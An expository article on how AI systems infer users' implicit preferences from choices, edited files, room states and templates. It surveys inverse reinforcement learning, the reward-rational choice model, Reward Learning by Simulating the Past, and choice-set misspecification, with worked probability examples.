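# Inferring What Users Prefer from What They Choose, Edit and Make

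## How a choice can be evidence of a preference

Preference inference is working out what a person wants from what they do. Economists have long done it with data on which cars people own and how they travel, and developmental psychologists study how small children do it. Engineers have built it into robots, recommender systems and, more recently, assistants that run on language models.

An assistant needs to infer preferences even for ordinary requests. Suppose a user hands over a forty-page document and types "summarize this report". The instruction specifies the kind of text to produce, but not its length or format, how much background the reader already has, or whether the figures matter more than the argument. Suppose the assistant can also see ten earlier summaries in the user's folder, all in bullet points. The user may well like bullet points, but the user's manager might insist on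 them, or an earlier assistant might have written all ten files and the user never bothered to change them.

In an instruction, the user tells the system what to do. The old summaries are artifacts, meaning things a person has made, chosen, changed or left in place. An artifact is at most evidence of an implicit preference, one that the person has not stated and an observer must infer. This difference matters most when an instruction and an artifact conflict. If the user writes "two paragraphs, please", the bulleted files no longer count as evidence of the format the user wants, because the user has just stated it.

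An instruction can also be evidence of a preference. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) studies an agent that books flights on a user's spoken or written request. The request determines which flight to book today, and it is also uncertain evidence of how much the user cares about price or carrier in general. The agent must use such evidence to book later flights without any instruction.

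### Inverse reinforcement learning

A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much a person values it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function, and the system learns by trial and error which behavior earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a person's behavior and works out the reward function behind it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000, partly because for many tasks nobody knows what reward function to write down. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the field together with a branch of econometrics that uses much the same mathematics, developed independently. The largest published real-world application they know of is in Google Maps, where engineers estimated travelers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved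 the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

The main difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behavior. In an extreme case from Rawat and Rust, each action's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reward function reproduces the person's behavior perfectly, but it can differ from the true one, and its predictions can fail when circumstances change. The bulleted summaries have the same problem. "Likes bullets" and "likes whatever the manager can skim" fit the folder equally well, but they lead to different predictions when the user writes for someone else.

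People also make mistakes, but their choices can still be evidence of what they prefer. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that an observer can accurately infer an agent's preferences even when the agent acts suboptimally by its own standards. To do this, the observer must assume something about how preferences lead to imperfect choices.

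### The reward-rational choice model

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, supply such an assumption and apply it very widely. They treat almost any piece of human behavior as a choice from a set of options, which the person makes more or less in line with what they value. In its simplest form the model is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. Here c is the option the person took, and C is the choice set, the options the person was in fact choosing among. The reward function is r, so r(c) is the value to that person of what c leads to. The exponential function, exp, turns every value into a positive number and gives better options a disproportionate share of the probability. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one.

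The remaining symbol, β, measures how reliably the person picks what they value. At β = 0 they pick at random. As β grows, they become nearly certain to pick the best option. A negative β would describe someone who leans toward the worst. Because β multiplies r, the same set of choices could come from a person with mild tastes who chooses carefully or one with strong tastes who chooses carelessly.

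Jeon and colleagues derive this exponential rule from the idea that people "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. The rule follows if a person's choices fall short of the best option by some fixed amount on average and the observer assumes nothing else about them. Economists and psychologists had already used the same rule for decades.

The left-hand side of the formula is a likelihood, the probability of the observed evidence if a given preference were the true one. To turn likelihoods into a belief about what the person prefers, the observer applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the likelihood of each candidate preference by how plausible that preference was beforehand (the prior) and rescaling the results so that they sum to one.

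People value outcomes, but what they choose is often a word, a click or a push. The full model therefore also includes what Jeon and colleagues call a grounding function, which maps each option to the outcome it would bring about, or to a range of likely outcomes. For a choice of summary format the mapping is trivial, since choosing the bulleted template produces a bulleted summary. The mapping is slightly less obvious for a robot's off switch. Pressing the switch leaves the robot standing where it stopped, and leaving it alone lets the robot finish what it was doing. Someone who presses it has shown that they would rather have the robot stopped than have it finish.

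With a choice set and a mapping to outcomes, the model can describe quite different kinds of behavior. In a comparison, the person sees two options and picks one, so the choice set is explicit. In a demonstration, the person shows how to do a task, and the options are all the ways they could have done it. In robotics, a correction is typically a shove to a robot's moving arm. The options are all the shoves the person could have given, and the mapping extends the chosen one smoothly to the rest of the movement. The model can even treat the state of the world as evidence of a choice. If a carpet lies pristine beside a well-used paved path, the people who live there have presumably been walking around the carpet, and a robot can infer that it should too.

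Giving an instruction is also a choice, so part of an instruction's meaning comes from the instructions the person could have given but didn't. A robot that stands still forever complies with "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said that instead.

In most of these cases, the observer assumes what the choice set is, and a different assumption can lead to a different conclusion. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model but treats a correction as a choice between only the original movement and the corrected one. On that reading, the person has shown that the new movement is better than the old. If the options are all possible shoves, the same shove supports the much stronger conclusion that the new movement is about the best available. Jeon and colleagues warn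 that an observer who gets an unseen choice set wrong may infer the wrong rewards, an error that is common with templates and defaults.

Most experiments with the model use feedback that people give on purpose. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six kinds, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, and noted that many other kinds are implicit. Folders of old summaries are implicit feedback, which has been studied less.

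### How much a single choice is worth

Suppose a user chooses between bullets and prose, and the assistant is weighing two hypotheses. Either the user values bullets 1 unit more than prose, or the user is indifferent. With β set to 1, a user who prefers bullets picks them with probability e / (e + 1), or about 0.73. An indifferent user picks them with probability 0.5.

The user picks bullets. If the assistant thought the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand, its belief that the user prefers bullets should rise slightly, from 0.50 to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.50) = 0.59.

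However strong the supposed preference, a single choice between two options can favor it over indifference by at most 2 to 1. The probability that a user who loves bullets picks them cannot exceed 1, and an indifferent user still picks them half the time. Starting from even odds, one choice of bullets can therefore raise the probability that the user prefers them to at most two thirds. The same choice is better evidence against a preference for prose. A user who preferred prose by 1 unit would pick bullets with probability 0.27, so the choice favors an equal preference for bullets by 2.7 to 1. This ratio has no upper limit as the supposed preference for prose gets stronger.

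Repeated choices are stronger evidence than a single choice if they are independent, because their likelihoods multiply. Five independent picks of bullets in a row raise the belief to 0.87, and ten raise it to 0.98. But if the user with the folder of ten summaries picked the format once and then made each new summary by copying the last file, the folder records only one choice, and the belief should be 0.59.

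The number of alternatives matters too. With ten formats to choose from, an indifferent user picks bullets only one time in ten, so the evidence for a preference can be as strong as 10 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 for two formats. Small children seem to grasp this. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment by Tamar Kushnir and colleagues in which three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs from a box of toys. Red discs made up all of the toys for some children, half for others, and only 18% for the rest. The children then chose which of three toys the puppet liked. Over two rounds, they chose the red disc an average of 0.96, 1.29 and 1.67 times, respectively. They drew the strongest conclusion when red discs were rarest, even though the puppet did the same thing each time.

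Lucas and colleagues found that the exponential choice rule, combined with Bayes' rule, predicts these answers closely. The fit was weakest for the box of only red discs, where the choice rule implies that the puppet's picks carry no information, but the children still leaned slightly toward the disc. That lean may be chance, but the fit improved when the researchers added the unseen option of doing something other than taking toys from the box. According to *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning*, later work has supported the same approach with adults in more complex settings.

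*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests how well an assistant can infer preferences from a few choices under good conditions. In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights, recommends one, and then learns which one a simulated user chose. There are 624 possible users, who differ in how they weigh departure time, duration, stops and cost. They are far easier to read than real users because they always take the flight they value most, their tastes never change, and the assistant sees every option they had. Even with these users, an ideal assistant, which applies Bayes' rule exactly, predicts 58% of the user's choices among new flights after one round and 81% after five.

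The language models in the study did much worse. Over the five rounds, GPT-4.1 Mini went from 40% to 42% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45% to 51%, where guessing would give 33%. Human volunteers went from 39% to 47%. Those models are now old and their scores are a poor guide to current ones, but the way they failed is instructive. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, an account of the same work, describes shortcuts such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight, which replaces evidence about the person with a belief about people in general.

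Training fixed much of the problem. A small open model, Gemma 2 9B, reached 61% after Qiu and colleagues trained it on the users' true choices, and 76% after they trained it on the ideal assistant's guesses, many of which were wrong. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) later examined the same trained models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. They found that the model trained on guesses agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on true choices. When the model trained on guesses disagreed, it tended to favor the ideal assistant's second choice. A model seems to learn to infer preferences better when it is trained on sensible guesses made under uncertainty than when it is trained on correct answers, which don't show how little the evidence supported each one.

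### Reading too much into a choice

Over-inference means concluding that a preference is stronger, broader, more lasting or more the user's own than the evidence supports. Jeon and colleagues produced a clear case in simulation. A person supervising a robot near lava could either correct its path or switch it off. The robot learned more when it also considered which kind of intervention the person had chosen, since switching it off when a correction was possible suggests that no correction would have been good enough. This worked as long as the person had weighed the two options. When the simulated person picked the kind of intervention at random and the robot still treated the choice as deliberate, its conclusions ended up far from what the evidence supported, and acting on them could be expected to give poor results. If the person did weigh the options, misjudging how carefully they had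 done so made little difference. The researchers advise dropping the assumption for people who show little sign of weighing the two kinds of intervention.

An assistant takes the same risk when it draws a conclusion from a user's choice to ask for a new draft instead of editing the old one. Some users decide between the two, but others press whichever button is closer. People also sometimes choose against their own preferences, as click histories show. When they do, a larger β only makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

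### What to ask about an artifact

How strongly the ten bulleted summaries indicate a preference depends on who made them, what options that person had, what the summaries were for, when they were made, and whether they are relevant to the current request.

The reward function in the formula is that of whoever made the choice, so summaries written by a colleague are evidence about the colleague. If an assistant wrote them and the user kept them, the user chose only to leave them alone, as someone with no view on bullets probably would have. The available options matter just as much. If company software offers only a single bulleted template, every user produces bullets with probability 1 whatever they like, so the files are no evidence of what they prefer, just like the puppet's picks from a box of only red discs.

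What a person values in a choice depends on its purpose. A user who writes bullets for a manager who reads on a phone may prefer to read prose. The age of a choice also matters, because tastes and skills change. A user who wrote ten bulleted summaries in the first month of a job may still have been finding out what worked. The standard methods mostly ignore such changes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that even earlier work that allowed for human error assumed that a person's way of behaving stays fixed over time.

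Finally, Larian and colleagues show that even unlimited feedback from a single environment can leave the reward function ambiguous, and that resolving the ambiguity often takes evidence from a different environment. If all ten summaries condense half-page meeting notes, another hundred like them would not show how this user wants the forty-page report summarized, but one summary of another long report might.

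## Inferring preferences from the state of a room

A room shows only where things ended up, so an observer has to work out what people did there before inferring what they wanted. People are good at this. *Traces of Our Past* (Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, 2024) reviews experiments in which people reconstructed someone's movements from a small pile of cookie crumbs. Children shown a picture of a dresser with some drawers open could judge how well the person who opened them had known where to look.

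*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) proposed that a robot could learn what people care about in a similar way. The paper aimed to fix a common fault in reward functions. A programmer has to specify both what the robot should do and everything it should leave alone, and the things to leave alone are easy to forget because they are already as people want them. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) gives the example of a robot waiter that earns one point for each dish it serves. That reward doesn't stop the robot from tracking oil across the furniture or knocking over the wine cabinet as it rushes.

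A robot can infer some of what people want from the state of a room, because they have usually lived there for some time before the robot arrives and have arranged the room to suit themselves. Suppose Alice asks a robot to go to the purple door, and a vase stands on the shortest path. She forgot to mention the vase, but it is still unbroken after all the time she has spent walking around the room. She would have broken it if she had wanted it broken, and she would probably have knocked it over at some point if she didn't care, so the robot can infer that she wants it intact.

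The state of a room is evidence of what Alice prefers when it took her effort to produce or maintain. An intact vase is informative because few of the preferences she might have would lead her to keep stepping around it. Dust on the vase is uninformative because it settles there whatever she wants. Apples don't get into a basket by themselves, so a basket of apples near a tree suggests that Alice wants apples picked.

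### How much an intact vase shows

Shah and Krasheninnikov call Alice's concern for the vase the only consistent explanation for why it is intact. That claim is stronger the more chances she had to break it. Suppose three equally short routes lead to the door and one of them crosses the vase. An indifferent person chooses at random and leaves the vase intact two times in three, while a careful person almost always leaves it intact. An intact vase after one trip therefore favors care over indifference by only about 1.5 to 1, which would raise the robot's belief that Alice cares from 50% to 60%.

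Ten intact vases, each of which survived a separate choice of route, favor care by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. That would raise the belief to 98%. A single vase that survived ten trips is equally good evidence, as long as Alice chose her route afresh each time rather than out of habit.

An intact vase is much stronger evidence that Alice does not want it broken than that she cares about keeping it intact. If someone who wanted it broken would take the route across the vase on 99 trips out of 100, a single safe trip favors care over wanting it broken by about 100 to 1. But if the vase stands in a corner where an indifferent person would walk into it on only one trip in 100, even ten safe trips favor care over indifference by just 1.1 to 1.

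### Reward Learning by Simulating the Past

Shah and colleagues turned the argument into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). They tested it in gridworlds, which are small floor plans made of squares, where a simulated person or robot moves one square at a time. The robot knows what every action does. It does not know Alice's reward function, which RLSP assumes is a weighted sum of features:

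r(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + …

Here the state s is a complete description of the room and whoever is in it. Each f measures one feature of the state, such as the number of broken vases or whether Alice is standing on a carpet, and each θ is the weight Alice puts on that feature. The robot has to find these weights to learn her reward function.

For any candidate weights, RLSP needs to predict how Alice would act. It applies the exponential rule of the reward-rational choice model to every step she takes:

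P(a | s, θ) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) is roughly the total reward Alice can expect if she takes action a now and keeps acting in the same imperfectly rational way until the robot arrives. The formula has no separate β because larger weights have the same effect as a larger β.

This rule gives a probability to every possible sequence of actions and their results. The robot saw none of them. It sees only the last state, s₀, the room as it stands when the robot arrives. RLSP therefore adds up the probabilities of all the pasts, each T steps long, that end in that state:

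P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past | θ)

The sum is the likelihood of the room's state. RLSP searches for the weights that maximize it, while a prior pulls every weight toward zero.

The search uses gradient ascent, which starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that raises the likelihood fastest. When actions have predictable results, the adjustment to each weight is proportional to a difference:

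(amount of the feature in the pasts that end in s₀) − (amount expected from the same starting points under the current weights)

Each possible past counts in proportion to its probability, given the observed room and the current weights. When the results of Alice's actions depend partly on chance, another term corrects for luck, since she could not have known how each action would turn out.

In the room with three routes, RLSP might start with Alice's weight on broken vases set to zero. None of the pasts that end with an intact vase contains a broken one, but with a weight of zero, Alice would break the vase on a third of trips. The difference, 0 − 1/3, is negative, so RLSP lowers the weight. At a weight of −2, the simulated Alice breaks the vase on only 6% of trips, and the adjustments become small. If the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the weight settles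 at about −0.28 after one safe trip and −1.25 after ten.

As the number of steps grows, there are soon too many possible pasts to list. With five possible moves per step, ten steps allow almost ten million sequences. Shah and colleagues instead use dynamic programming, which computes the probability of each state at one step from the probabilities at the previous step and updates the gradient along the way. This works as long as the computer can list every state.

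The robot must then combine what it has inferred with the task Alice set. RLSP simply adds the two sets of weights:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ · θ_spec

Here θ_spec is the reward the designer specified, and λ controls how much it counts. Shah and colleagues also tried using the specified reward as the center of the prior for Alice's weights, which looks more principled but performed about the same. They point out that this prior is flawed because Alice gives the robot a task when she wants something to change, so the specified reward will differ predictably from the preferences that produced the room.

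### Five test rooms

Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with three simpler ways to control the robot. In the simplest, the robot follows the specified reward alone. Another adds a penalty for any change in the room's features. The third uses relative reachability, a measure from Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, which penalizes the robot for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. The results follow, with two versions of the batteries room.

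| Test room | Specified reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, full task specified | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Batteries, part of the task specified | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
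| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the first room, RLSP correctly learned that Alice dislikes broken vases. Because most routes to her door happen to cross carpets, it also inferred that she slightly likes standing on them. This small over-inference disappeared when the robot no longer treated Alice's starting position as known.

The toy train runs around a track and breaks if someone steps on it. The robot penalized for any change broke the train immediately to stop it from moving. RLSP put no weight on the train's location, because no preference about it would help explain the state of the room.

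In the apple room the specified reward was zero, and the only clue was a basket that had been empty and now held two apples. RLSP inferred that the robot should pick more apples. The penalties could not produce this because they only discourage change. Shah and colleagues are unsure that this behavior is desirable, since a robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of one Alice has set.

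In the batteries room, the train stops after ten steps unless someone gives it a new battery. There were two batteries at the start and one when the robot arrived. In the harder version, the specified reward is only for standing at the purple door. Both penalties treat using up the last battery as damage, so the train stops. RLSP keeps the train running, but it also infers that Alice dislikes having batteries around, because that would explain the missing battery almost as well as her wanting the train to run. This mistake is harmless when the robot can only put batteries in the train, but it might not be if the room had a trash can the robot could throw them into.

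RLSP failed on the far-away vase. Alice started in the bottom left corner, and the vase was far from her shortest path but on the robot's. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so RLSP gave broken vases a weight close to zero and the robot walked through the vase. The inference was sound, since the room contained almost no evidence either way, but the robot then acted as if no evidence of a preference meant no preference. The penalties protected the vase because they do not depend on what Alice did.

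The robot spared the far-away vase when it did not know where Alice had started. It considered the possibility that she had set out from the purple door, in which case her shortest path would have crossed the vase. Shah and colleagues present this as a benefit of uncertainty, because it makes the robot consider a wider range of pasts. But in this room the robot got the right answer by considering that Alice might have had a chance to break the vase, even though she never did.

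RLSP also needs an assumed value for T, the length of time Alice has been acting. If T is too short, almost any goal could explain her few actions, and the robot learns little. If T is too long, the robot still learns what to avoid, because a vase that has stayed intact for longer is better evidence of care. But it gets worse at learning which tasks to do, because someone who picked two apples in 100 steps cannot have wanted them much. In the worst cases, the robot did about as well as it would have with the specified reward alone.

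### Why the inferred reward favors the status quo

RLSP assumes that the room's current state resulted from Alice pursuing her preferences. The weights that best explain the room therefore tend to rate it about as highly as any possible room. If the robot has the option of doing nothing, that is often the best action under the inferred reward. Shah calls this a "status quo bias" in the doctoral dissertation *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*.

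The bias helps when the robot needs to know what to leave alone, but it is a problem when Alice wants something changed. If her room is messy, the inferred reward gives the robot no reason to tidy it, even if she has just asked it to. When the two rewards are added, how the robot resolves this conflict depends on the size of λ, which can't be inferred from the room.

Shah and colleagues suggest separating Alice's errands, such as walking to the black door, from her wish to keep certain things as they are, such as the vase. The robot could then combine only that wish with its instructions. Errands differ from person to person, while the wish to keep vases whole is widely shared, so evidence from several people might help the robot tell the two apart. The robot could also ask Alice whenever the inferred reward conflicts with the one it was given. Shah's dissertation treats the inferred reward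 as a starting belief, which the robot updates as it interacts with her. That seems the best use for it, because an explicit request can then outweigh what the robot inferred from the room.

Penalties on side effects favor the status quo even more strongly, because they also discourage changes that people want. Shah and Krasheninnikov describe a robot that goes out to buy coffee because making it would have an "impact" on the water and the coffee maker. Attainable utility preservation, a later and more refined method from Alexander Turner and colleagues, penalizes actions that greatly change how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on it and adjusts the size of the penalty while the agent runs, with a guaranteed limit on how often violations occur. None of these methods uses information about Alice, so they still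 work when she has left no evidence, as with the far-away vase, but they cannot distinguish a used battery from a broken vase.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) objects that impact measures require an agent to observe the state of its environment, which it often cannot do fully in the open world. RLSP has the same problem and a further one, because it also requires knowledge of how the state came about.

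### From small grids to simulated bodies

RLSP relied heavily on hand-written features and on complete knowledge of how the world works. A robot that did not know that dust settles by itself might conclude that Alice likes dusty vases. Without "number of broken vases" as a feature, the robot could have explained the room equally well with a reward for having every object exactly where it is.

*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced some of this with neural networks. The method, Deep RLSP, still needs a simulator but not a list of states. One network learns features by compressing examples of random movement. Two others learn to work backward from a given state. One predicts the action that came just before, and the other predicts the state in which that action began.

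The algorithm starts at the observed state and simulates a possible past. From the point it reaches, it simulates forward, using behavior that suits the current guess about the reward, and compares the features of the two simulations. If the current guess is that the user wants the vase broken, the vase is intact in the backward simulation but broken in the forward one, so the algorithm raises the reward for intact vases. It begins with pasts one step long and gradually extends them, which turned out to be crucial.

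With the original hand-written features, Deep RLSP succeeded in every gridworld where RLSP had. Lindner and colleagues then tested it on simulated bodies, including a two-legged runner called the Cheetah. The "user" was another program they had trained on the true reward, and Deep RLSP saw only one or a few moments of its behavior. At running forward, the trained program scored 13,236, while Deep RLSP scored 4,591 from a single state and 6,917 from ten. Teaching this through human feedback takes far more effort. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives a figure of 750 comparisons between video clips.

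However, a much simpler method did as well or better at running. It ignored the past and rewarded the figure for staying close to the observed features. It scored 6,466 from a single state when running forward, and 12,443 when running backward, against 5,730 for Deep RLSP. The observed state includes the speed of every joint, so one moment of running already reveals most of the task.

Simulating the past helped more when the task was harder to infer from a single state. Given one state of the Cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance fairly well, though the figure sometimes fell over. The simpler method produced nothing similar. Deep RLSP needed about 50 states to learn jumping properly, probably because one moment in midair does not show the rest of the jump. Lindner and colleagues judged these skills by watching videos because they had no score to compare. They also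 found the backward models hard to train.

Both versions assume that the person has finished when the observer arrives, so a half-packed suitcase on the bed would look like the result Alice wanted. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) dropped this assumption in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*. Their method infers which of several goals a person is pursuing from one snapshot taken partway through. They also criticized RLSP as highly sensitive to the choice of T, and their own method considers pasts of every length.

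Chandra and colleagues borrowed their technique from computer graphics. Rendering software usually traces light backward from the camera, because most rays that leave a lamp never reach the camera. Their algorithm similarly traces paths backward from the person's current position, because most paths from possible starting points would never pass through it. The algorithm needed about 10 samples for each possible goal, while an earlier method needed over 300,000.

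In one task, someone is spelling a word with lettered blocks when a fire alarm interrupts. The observer must guess the word, and which blocks the person touched, from what is left on the table. The algorithm's answers in this and other tasks correlated strongly with those of 200 human participants. That makes it a good model of how people interpret a scene, but the correlation doesn't show whether their interpretations are correct. The algorithm also chooses from a short list of goals it is given, while RLSP estimates how much a person cares about each feature.

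### Other explanations for the same room

Most rooms are shaped by more than one person. Lindner and colleagues note that their model attributes everything to a single person, although people limit what others can do. If one housemate wants the window open and the other wants it shut, a half-open window may match neither one's preference. Even a room with one occupant can reflect several sets of tastes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that preferences visible in a state may date from different times and conflict.

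In Housekeep, a dataset of household rearrangement tasks, crowd-sourced annotators mark acceptable places for each object, and they often disagree. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) combines their answers into one "user", who wants each object in the kind of place the annotators accepted most often. Pans, for example, go in a top cabinet. This is convenient for testing, but there may be no annotator who would put everything where this user wants it.

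A tidy state can also result from a rule. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) considers someone who crosses a room to return a tray. That person may like returning trays, or may be following a norm. RLSP can explain the effort only through preferences, so it would infer that the person values returned trays. A robot that acted on this inference in the person's own kitchen could easily be wrong.

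Neglect causes the opposite error. Lindner and colleagues mention Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. Suppose a person with free time who likes tidiness leaves a room messy 10% of the time, and one who doesn't care leaves it messy 80% of the time. A messy room then favors indifference by 8 to 1. If Bob works double shifts, someone in his position who likes tidiness might leave the room messy 70% of the time, and the ratio falls to about 1.1 to 1. A robot that doesn't know about the double shifts will treat the mess as strong evidence that Bob doesn't care about tidiness, when it is almost no evidence.

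Poverty also limits the options a person can choose from. A mattress on the floor may be there because its owner likes sleeping low, or because a bed costs too much. In principle RLSP can handle this, since it simulates only actions that the person could have taken, but somebody would have to tell the robot what the person could afford and whether the landlord had chosen the carpet.

A robot can deal with accidents more easily if it knows how often they happen. If a cat would probably have broken the vase whatever Alice did, the pieces on the floor are weak evidence that she didn't care. People readily make this kind of allowance. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner report that people usually take order as a sign that someone has been present, but that this tendency can vanish or even reverse when a natural force such as gravity could have produced the order. Nature can also satisfy a preference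 without any human effort. Shah and colleagues give the example that RLSP would not infer that people want oxygen in the air, even though they want it very much.

More recent work on household robots combines the state of the room with other evidence. The robot in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) uses both the partly arranged room and earlier observations of the user putting things away. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Meng and Carreno-Medrano (2025) explicitly model the reasons for a placement. A mug might be on a particular shelf because it fits there, because its owner uses it often, because it belongs with the coffee, or because that is where people expect to find mugs. Where the next object should go depends on which reason applies. A planner that used participants' own priorities among these four reasons produced arrangements close to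 theirs.

Sometimes the state of a room gives too little guidance to place an object. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) notes that methods based on context alone may struggle in sparsely furnished scenes, and that preferences become harder to infer as rooms fill with furniture and clutter. Its robot therefore decides whether to place an object before deciding where.

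## Choosing a template or keeping a default

When a user picks a template for a report or slide deck, an assistant can usually see which one they picked but not which others they considered. If the software offers ten templates, one user might compare all ten, another might look only at the first two, and a third might start typing in the one already open. All three may end up with identical files, but the files are not equally good evidence of what each user prefers.

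Some systems already treat a template as evidence of taste. *SlideTailor* (Zeng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that turns scientific papers into slides. The user supplies a slide template and an example paper with its slides. The system infers from the template how the user likes slides to look, and from the example how they like to select and order the content. The researchers call the preferences in such files "implicit, entangled, and unlabeled".

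A user who supplies a template for today's slides has more or less given an instruction, so copying its look takes little inference. Using the same look for the user's next deck would mean inferring a preference. In their experiments, Zeng and colleagues paired each paper with a template drawn at random from a set of ten, and a language model rated how closely the slides matched it. The best version scored 98 out of 100, so the system can copy a template well. But no user had chosen these templates, and the experiments did not test whether the system could infer a preference from one. Zeng and colleagues also mention that people often reuse institutional templates, but this may only show what the institution likes.

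### The peanut shopper

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when a system is wrong about the options a person was choosing among. In one example, a supermarket sells an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheaper pack that looks dull but contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

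Suppose the shopper would have valued the cheap pack 1 unit more than the flashy one, but didn't notice it. They would have bought the flashy pack whatever they preferred, so the purchase is no evidence either way. But if the robot applies the exponential choice formula to both packs, with β set to 1, it will calculate that the purchase was 2.7 times as likely if the shopper prefers the flashy pack by 1 unit than if they prefer the cheap one by 1 unit. Over ten such trips, the robot will come to favor the wrong answer by about 22,000 to 1.

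### Five kinds of error

Freedman and colleagues classify these errors by how the options the system assumes compare with the person's real options, and by whether the person had access to the best option on either list. They tested each class in simulation on four grids with lava in some squares. A simulated person demonstrated the best path from a limited set, and a robot inferred how much the person minded touching lava and taking longer. For each class, they tried 24 random pairs of real and assumed sets of options.

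| Class | Options the system assumes | Did the person have the best option? | Robot's typical confidence | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only some of the real ones | Yes | Too high | 0.04 |
| A2 | All the real ones, plus others | Yes | Too low | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some of the real ones, plus others | Yes | Too high | −0.001 |
| B2 | All the real ones, plus others | No | Too low | 0.228 |
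| B3 | Some of the real ones, plus others | No | Mixed | 2.059 |

Regret here is the reward the robot loses by acting on what it inferred from the wrong choice set instead of the right one. It is negative when the mistake happens to help. The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong choice set often did not change the robot's reward.

Errors did little harm on average when the person had access to the best option. A1 and A2 are mirror images. If the system's list is too short, swapping it with the person's makes it too long. The person still picks the same option, and any loss from the original error becomes an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that regret averages exactly zero if every case is as likely as its mirror image. Software probably doesn't meet that condition. Its developers know the whole template catalog but not which templates a user noticed, so the list they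 assume will more often be too long than too short.

The worst errors were in class B3, where the largest regret was 24.7, compared with 1.6 in B2 and 1.2 in A3. Suppose a user likes plain documents, but their company offers only three ornate templates, so they pick the least ornate. If the system models this as a choice between that template and nine plain ones, it will wrongly infer that the user likes ornament, because they picked the most ornate template on its list. In one of the paper's examples, the robot likewise inferred that a person wanted a long path with plenty of lava, when they wanted neither.

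A list that includes all the real options gives some protection. If the system's list also includes the other two company templates, it can infer that the user avoided the most ornate ones. But this only works if the person had at least two options. The peanut shopper had one, so the robot learned the opposite of the truth even though its list included everything the shopper could have chosen. The one-option case is common in software, because a user who never looks past the default template has considered only one. *Introduction to choice set misspecification in reward*, an online explainer of the paper, nevertheless dismisses this case as impractical.

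Freedman and colleagues also tested a more realistic error. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, since people often take "goal" to mean the place to finish. The robot's list also included a path that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. The robot wrongly assumed that the person had considered and rejected this path. This one wrong assumption led it to infer a badly wrong reward function, with a regret of 0.67.

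The same kind of error can affect the training of language models. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback and Active Teacher Selection (RLHF and ATS)* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), summarizes a talk in which Freedman listed wrong assumptions about choice sets among the problems of training AI systems on human feedback.

### What one pick is worth

As with the summary formats, one pick from n templates can favor a strong preference over indifference by at most n to 1. The table applies this limit to a system that starts with even odds and assumes the user compared all ten templates.

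| What the user did | Most the pick can be worth | Belief it can justify | Belief if the system assumes ten options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared ten templates | 10 to 1 | 91% | 91% |
| Compared two templates | 2 to 1 | 67% | 91% |
| Never looked past the default | 1 to 1 | 50% | 91% |

The error grows with repetition. Three independent picks between two templates provide evidence of at most 8 to 1, but a system that assumes the user had ten options each time may treat it as 1,000 to 1. If the user kept the default all three times without looking at anything else, the evidence is still 1 to 1.

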